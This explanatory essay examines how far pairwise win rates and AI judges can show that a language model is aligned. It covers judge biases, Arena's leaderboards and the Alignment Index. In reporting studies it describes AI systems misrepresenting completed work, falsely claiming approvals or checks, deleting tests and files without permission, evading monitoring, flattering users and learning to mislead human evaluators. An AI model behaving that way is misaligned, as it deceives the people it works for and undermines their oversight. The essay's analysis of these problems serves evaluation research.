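Judges also differ in the length they prefer, so a length correction fitted to one judge may be wrong for another. Soumik found that judges from the Llama and Gemini families preferred expanded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise ones. When one answer was cut off, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

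Formatting may now be the larger problem. The preference Soumik measured was mostly for markdown, the simple code chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points, over plain prose. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed GPT-4o's choice in 39.4% of cases, and changing their length reversed it in 36.6%.

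Human voters respond to presentation too. In 2024, LMArena introduced style control, which adjusts its ratings for length and markdown, and found that the ranking changed. The method resembles Dubois and colleagues' regression. A Bradley-Terry fit is a logistic regression, so it can include terms for differences in style. The fitted strengths then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Hu and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a table or a numbered list sometimes makes an answer clearer.

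### Judges that prefer their own answers

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be right. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The team had too little data to conclude that the bias was real.

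In *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published on 30 September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, if people chose a model's responses 40% of the time, the model itself would choose them 68% of the time. Comparing AI judges with human voters removes some of the effect of quality, since people should also prefer a better answer, but human votes are noisy. If people spot the better answer 60% of the time and an AI judge spots it 80% of the time, a model that writes good answers will seem to favour itself even when it is only judging more consistently than people. *PRIMEAPE* corrects for this by subtracting the excess preference that six unrelated judges show for the same model.

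Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers, which don't need human votes. They found that much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were better. For other tasks, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, compared nine judges with expert annotators and found that some overrated their own outputs and those of models from the same family.

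Medicine provides the largest recent estimate. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the team calculated

$$\text{bias} = \text{average rank from the seven other judges} - \text{rank from the model's own judge}$$

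All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average, even when the others ranked those answers near the bottom. The judges all saw the same answers, so differences in quality can't explain the gap. Part of it arises because each of the other judges also moves its own answer up, which pushes the rest down. If all eight do this equally, each ranks its own answer about 1.07 places higher than a neutral judge would. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

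This measure still can't separate favouritism from shared opinion. A model that rates one drug as the best treatment will recommend it and will also prefer answers that recommend it. The distinction hardly matters to someone choosing a medical AI, because the ranking is skewed either way.

Awuni and colleagues looked for the same effect between relatives. No model in their study judged its own outputs, but each judge saw answers from another model in its own family. The obvious measure compares the support that a judge gives its own family with the support that it gives the others. By that measure Qwen looked strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi not at all. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and the measure mostly picked up that difference. Comparing how different judges treated the same family gave another picture:

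| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average difference of 6.7 points is large compared with the gaps on leaderboards. The median gap between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval top ten that the team examined was 1.09 points.

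Familiar wording may explain much of this. Awuni and colleagues measured how well each judge predicted the text it was reading. They found that, on average, a judge gave each token in text from its own model family about twice the probability it gave tokens from other families. Controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%, although that does not prove that familiarity caused it.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200. The judges then scored the selections. Self-preference disappeared after the team adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges whose scores varied too little to tell the selections apart. Together, the two experiments suggest that judges respond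 more to how their own text reads than to the choices behind it, though selecting story elements is very different from an ordinary chatbot request.

A judge that cannot solve a problem will often vote for a wrong answer, whoever wrote it, so a vote for its own wrong answer is not necessarily self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore compared how often judges wrongly voted for their own answers with how often they wrongly voted for other models' answers. With this comparison, only 51% of the self-preference findings remained statistically significant.

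Hiding which model wrote each answer is sensible, but it does not stop judges from favouring their own. In Chae and colleagues' second experiment, describing a selection as the judge's own, whether or not it was, raised its average score from about 4.5 to 4.9 out of 7. But in the medical study, judges that could not see the model names favoured their own answers slightly more than judges that could. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different families, though Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's mix of judges altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

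### Scoring outputs one at a time

Some of these biases may come from the comparison itself. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges preferred wordiness and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compared two outputs than when they scored each one alone. When two answers are side by side, a superficial difference is easy to notice and use as a tiebreaker. The paper's remedy, PRePair, has the judge analyse each output separately before comparing them. This improved results on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes misleadingly attractive answers.

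Single scoring also removes position bias between the two outputs, since the judge sees only one at a time. A judge that gives each output one fixed score also cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on the same prompt. However, single scoring is worse at distinguishing outputs of similar quality. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of non-tied comparisons whether it compared answers or scored them singly, but single scoring produced more ties. Zheng and colleagues also expected single scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changed.

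Arena uses single scoring to rate new models before enough people have voted. Its AutoEval system, introduced in July 2026, relies on a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. The system generates the new model's responses to real prompts from the site and scores each one separately. It then converts the scores into win probabilities and adds these to the usual ranking as if they were votes. According to Arena, the reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a test on models released after its training data ended, AutoEval's ranking correlated with the ranking from human votes at more than 0.98. It picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their ratings differed by over 10 points.

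That is accuracy at predicting how Arena's voters choose. A reward model trained on their votes also learns their preference for length and formatting, so AutoEval needs style control for the same reason the human leaderboard does.

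## What a win rate shows about alignment

Ouyang and colleagues judged InstructGPT by whether it was helpful, truthful and harmless, which is a workable definition of alignment. A high win rate is good evidence that a model is helpful and follows instructions, as far as its judges can tell. To conclude that the model is also better aligned, one has to add four premises:

1. People prefer what is good for them.
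2. Judges can see what matters.
3. Averaging over many comparisons keeps what matters.
4. The win rate stays valid after developers train models to raise it.

All four hold for many everyday requests, which makes the inference tempting. None of them holds in general.

### People prefer what is good for them

Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula knows best what they wanted and soon finds out whether the formula works, so their preference is good evidence of which answer is better. It is weaker evidence when people ask about their own decisions, quarrels or beliefs, because they may prefer an answer that flatters them. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

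In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

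Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used the model. The results were positive, as were most of the automated tests. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. OpenAI's account gives no figures, so it is unclear how much the side-by-side comparisons contributed.

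One can still defend the premise by arguing that people do prefer what is good for them once they have used a model for a while, and that perhaps evaluators ask too early. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the release, partly from user feedback. In its first statement, which a user quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

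Research on personal advice makes that defence harder to accept. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception. The team then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who used a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

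Each participant used only one version, so the experiments measured ratings rather than head-to-head choices. They also measured people's intentions rather than their later behavior. But if users want to return to the sycophantic model, giving them more time may not correct their judgment. The ratings also leave out the other person in the quarrel, who bears some of the harm.

### Judges can see what matters

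Recognising good work is usually easier than producing it. A reader who could not write a clear summary can often pick the clearer of two. Judging becomes unreliable when an error takes longer to find than the judge is willing to look, and training can make such errors more common.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, on questions about long texts and on programming problems. The researchers, who knew the correct answers, found that after RLHF the model's answers convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Nobody had trained the model to mislead, but it had learned, for example, to support wrong answers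 with selective or invented evidence, because that earned approval.

One response is to give judges more information or stricter criteria. InstructGPT's labellers already had such criteria, though the team still tested truthfulness and toxicity separately. *EigenBench*, by Chang, Piff and colleagues, has models judge one another on a stated value, such as kindness, and combines their verdicts in a weighted average. This makes it clear what a win means, but it does not help if most of the models share a blind spot.

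Arena has tried the reply on a much larger scale. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional leaderboard that combines votes with fact-checks. The system takes a random sample of contests and breaks each answer into separate claims. It drops any claim that nobody could check on the web, such as an opinion or a detail of a story, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true. If the average probability is *q_A* for one answer and *q_B* for the other, the result of the factual contest is

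$$f = \sigma\big((q_A - q_B)/t\big)$$

where *t* is a constant that makes these results vary about as much as human votes do. An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true on the whole, and beats one whose claims are false on the whole. Arena then fits a single set of Bradley-Terry strengths to both kinds of result by minimising

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

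plus a small penalty on extreme strengths. Each *L* measures how badly the strengths fit that kind of result, and the weight *w* is 25% by default.

Arena checked more than 2 million claims this way. It found only a weak positive correlation between a model's factuality score and its score from votes. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as *w* increased. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

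False claims were common enough to matter. In text contests, 87% of the checked claims were true, and the average answer made five. If errors were independent, about half of the answers with five claims would contain at least one false one. (Errors probably cluster in bad answers, which would make the true share lower.)

The reply therefore works, in that a better-informed judge produces a different and more truthful ranking. But the method gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong publication date. Padding would also raise a score. An answer with one true claim and one false one averages about 50%, and adding eight trivial truths would raise that to 90%. Votes should limit such padding to some extent, but voters and AI judges have often rewarded length. The fact-checks also cover only claims that can be checked online, because Arena's *How to see AI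 Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* defines factuality as agreement with credible online sources. They would not catch a sycophantic answer that contained no false statement.

Visitors have to switch the adjustment on, so the default leaderboard still relies on votes without the fact-checks.

### Averaging keeps what matters

Suppose a model wins 70% of its comparisons, but in 2% of all comparisons it wins by deceiving the judge, for instance by claiming to have run a test it never ran. If the judges caught every deception and scored those wins as losses, the win rate would fall to 68%. On Arena's scale, the model's lead over its opponent would shrink from 147 points to 131. An evaluator would need about 4,100 comparisons of each version, honest and deceptive, to distinguish a difference of two percentage points from chance.

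A rate of 2% is realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, AI models that write and run code with little supervision. Severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitoring each occurred in around 2% of sessions. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. One agent failed to convert a test, deleted it, and then announced that it had converted the set of tests.

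A win rate correctly describes the typical comparison, but like any average, it hides rare events. People do not judge trustworthiness by the typical case. For example, they would not trust an accountant who embezzles from 2% of clients, even if the other 98% were treated honestly.

Counting preferences differently can't easily make a win rate reflect the severity of harm. Zhang and Ranganath's conditions tie each case's weight to how common it is, and even their log-odds version counts an answer that judges reject for deception the same as one they reject for bad grammar. To weight harm by its severity, an evaluator needs information that the verdicts do not contain.

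Averaging also hides how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of users find answer A slightly better than answer B, while for the other 40% A is worthless and B is ideal:

| Users | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

If everyone votes for the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the time, even though B is worth almost twice as much to the average user.

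Real votes are noisier, and here the noise helps. Suppose each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model and picks A with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_A - u_B)\big)$$

where the *u* values are those in the table and β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If β is 10, the mild majority picks A only 73% of the time, the minority almost never does, and A's win rate is 44%. B correctly comes out ahead. If β is 30, the majority picks A 95% of the time, and A wins 57% overall. As voters become more consistent, their votes carry less information about how much they care.

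Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how bad this can get in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any model could give users to the average value the trained model gives them. No training method based on comparisons can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. Standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, even without its penalty for moving away from the original model. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no upper limit, depending on which pairs of outputs people compare.

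Nash learning from human feedback reaches β/2 by training a model to win at least half the time against any opponent. So the win rate is a better training target here than a single reward score fitted to everyone's votes. These are worst cases, so they are weak evidence of how much value a typical chatbot loses. Still, they show that even unlimited, honest votes would not be enough to find the model that serves users best on average.

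*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawn update, noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. Reporting separate win rates for different groups of users would reveal some of the disagreement among them, but only if evaluators know which groups to separate.

### The measure stays valid under training

A win rate may be much less informative about a model trained to win comparisons than about one whose developers ignored the metric. In the metric's defence, training on preferences often produces real improvement. For example, labellers who had supplied none of InstructGPT's training data also preferred its outputs.

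How long the improvement lasts depends on how hard developers optimise, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern more precisely by replacing the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which could supply as many preference labels as they needed. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

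One of their methods was to sample many answers and keep the one that the small reward model scored highest. The gold score then followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started, and *a* and *b* are constants for a given reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back at its starting level by *d* = *a*/*b*. Reinforcement learning produced a different curve with a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more training data put off the decline.

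In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3%, with 14% more deceptive marketing. Vote share rose by 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation, and social media engagement rose by 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation. Deception and disinformation increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The audiences were also AI models, so real people might have been harder or easier to fool.

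On Arena, it is difficult to tell how much a model has improved and how much it has adapted to the platform. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites research suggesting that a model's ranking there may partly reflect such adaptation, and Meta openly attempted it with a customised version of Llama 4. In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on 5 million of the site's votes, combined with explicit quality criteria, and that the model had risen to second place on the site's image leaderboard. Voters on the same site supplied both the training data and the test, so although the images may well be better, the ranking alone cannot show how much of the gain would carry over to other users.

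In November, Arena described a reward model that scores an application only by having an AI agent operate it. Training on this reward raised a model's rating by 50 Arena points, which corresponds to winning about 57% of contests against the earlier version. The reward came from using the applications, so the gain is better evidence that they had improved than a gain from training on votes would be. Any win rate is most credible when developers have trained on something else.

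### Arena's measures without pairwise votes

Arena itself has stopped relying on pairwise votes for agents. Its Agent Arena leaderboard, launched on 4 June 2026, assigns models at random to real sessions in which people ask an agent to write code, do research or create documents. As Arena explains, the system then records how each session went instead of asking the user to compare two answers. At launch it used five signals:

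- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- **Praise versus complaint:** whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaint.
- **Steerability:** whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it.
- **Bash recovery:** how many further commands the agent needed after one of its own had failed.
- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist.

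For each signal, a model's score is its average result minus the average for a baseline, usually an even mix of all the models. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, since no model systematically gets easier users or tasks. Changing the baseline can reorder models ranked by win rate, but it cannot reorder them here because it shifts every model's score by the same amount.

The signals are still limited by what users can see, because three of the five depend on the user's reaction. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may click "approve", and the unfinished job then counts as a confirmed success. Failed commands and invented tools are harder to hide, because the computer records them whether or not the user notices.

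The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October 2026, tests for such behaviour directly. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions and is meant to measure how well their actions match human intent. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have performed checks.

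Arena lists alignment separately from its rankings for work, coding and chat. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), as of 22 November, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked second but GPT-6.1 Sol only 13th. The comparison is loose because the dates and sets of models differ, but it suggests that the best coding agents are not always the best-behaved.

Following a user's intent is also only part of alignment, because some users intend harm. According to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena published a separate safety ranking on 3 December of 15 open-weight models, which complied with dangerous requests in about 15% of runs. If the people making those requests had been the judges, they would probably have preferred the models that complied.

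Arena also earns money from companies it ranks. AI developers and other businesses pay it for detailed evaluations based on its users' activity. By June 2026, these evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so the income is not guaranteed to recur. Arena announced the Alignment Index alongside a funding round that valued the company at $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

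None of this shows that the rankings favour paying customers. But users choose the better response in a pairwise vote, whereas an alignment index requires Arena to decide which behaviour counts as a failure and how much each failure matters. Those decisions affect the standing of its own customers, so outsiders have good reason to check them.
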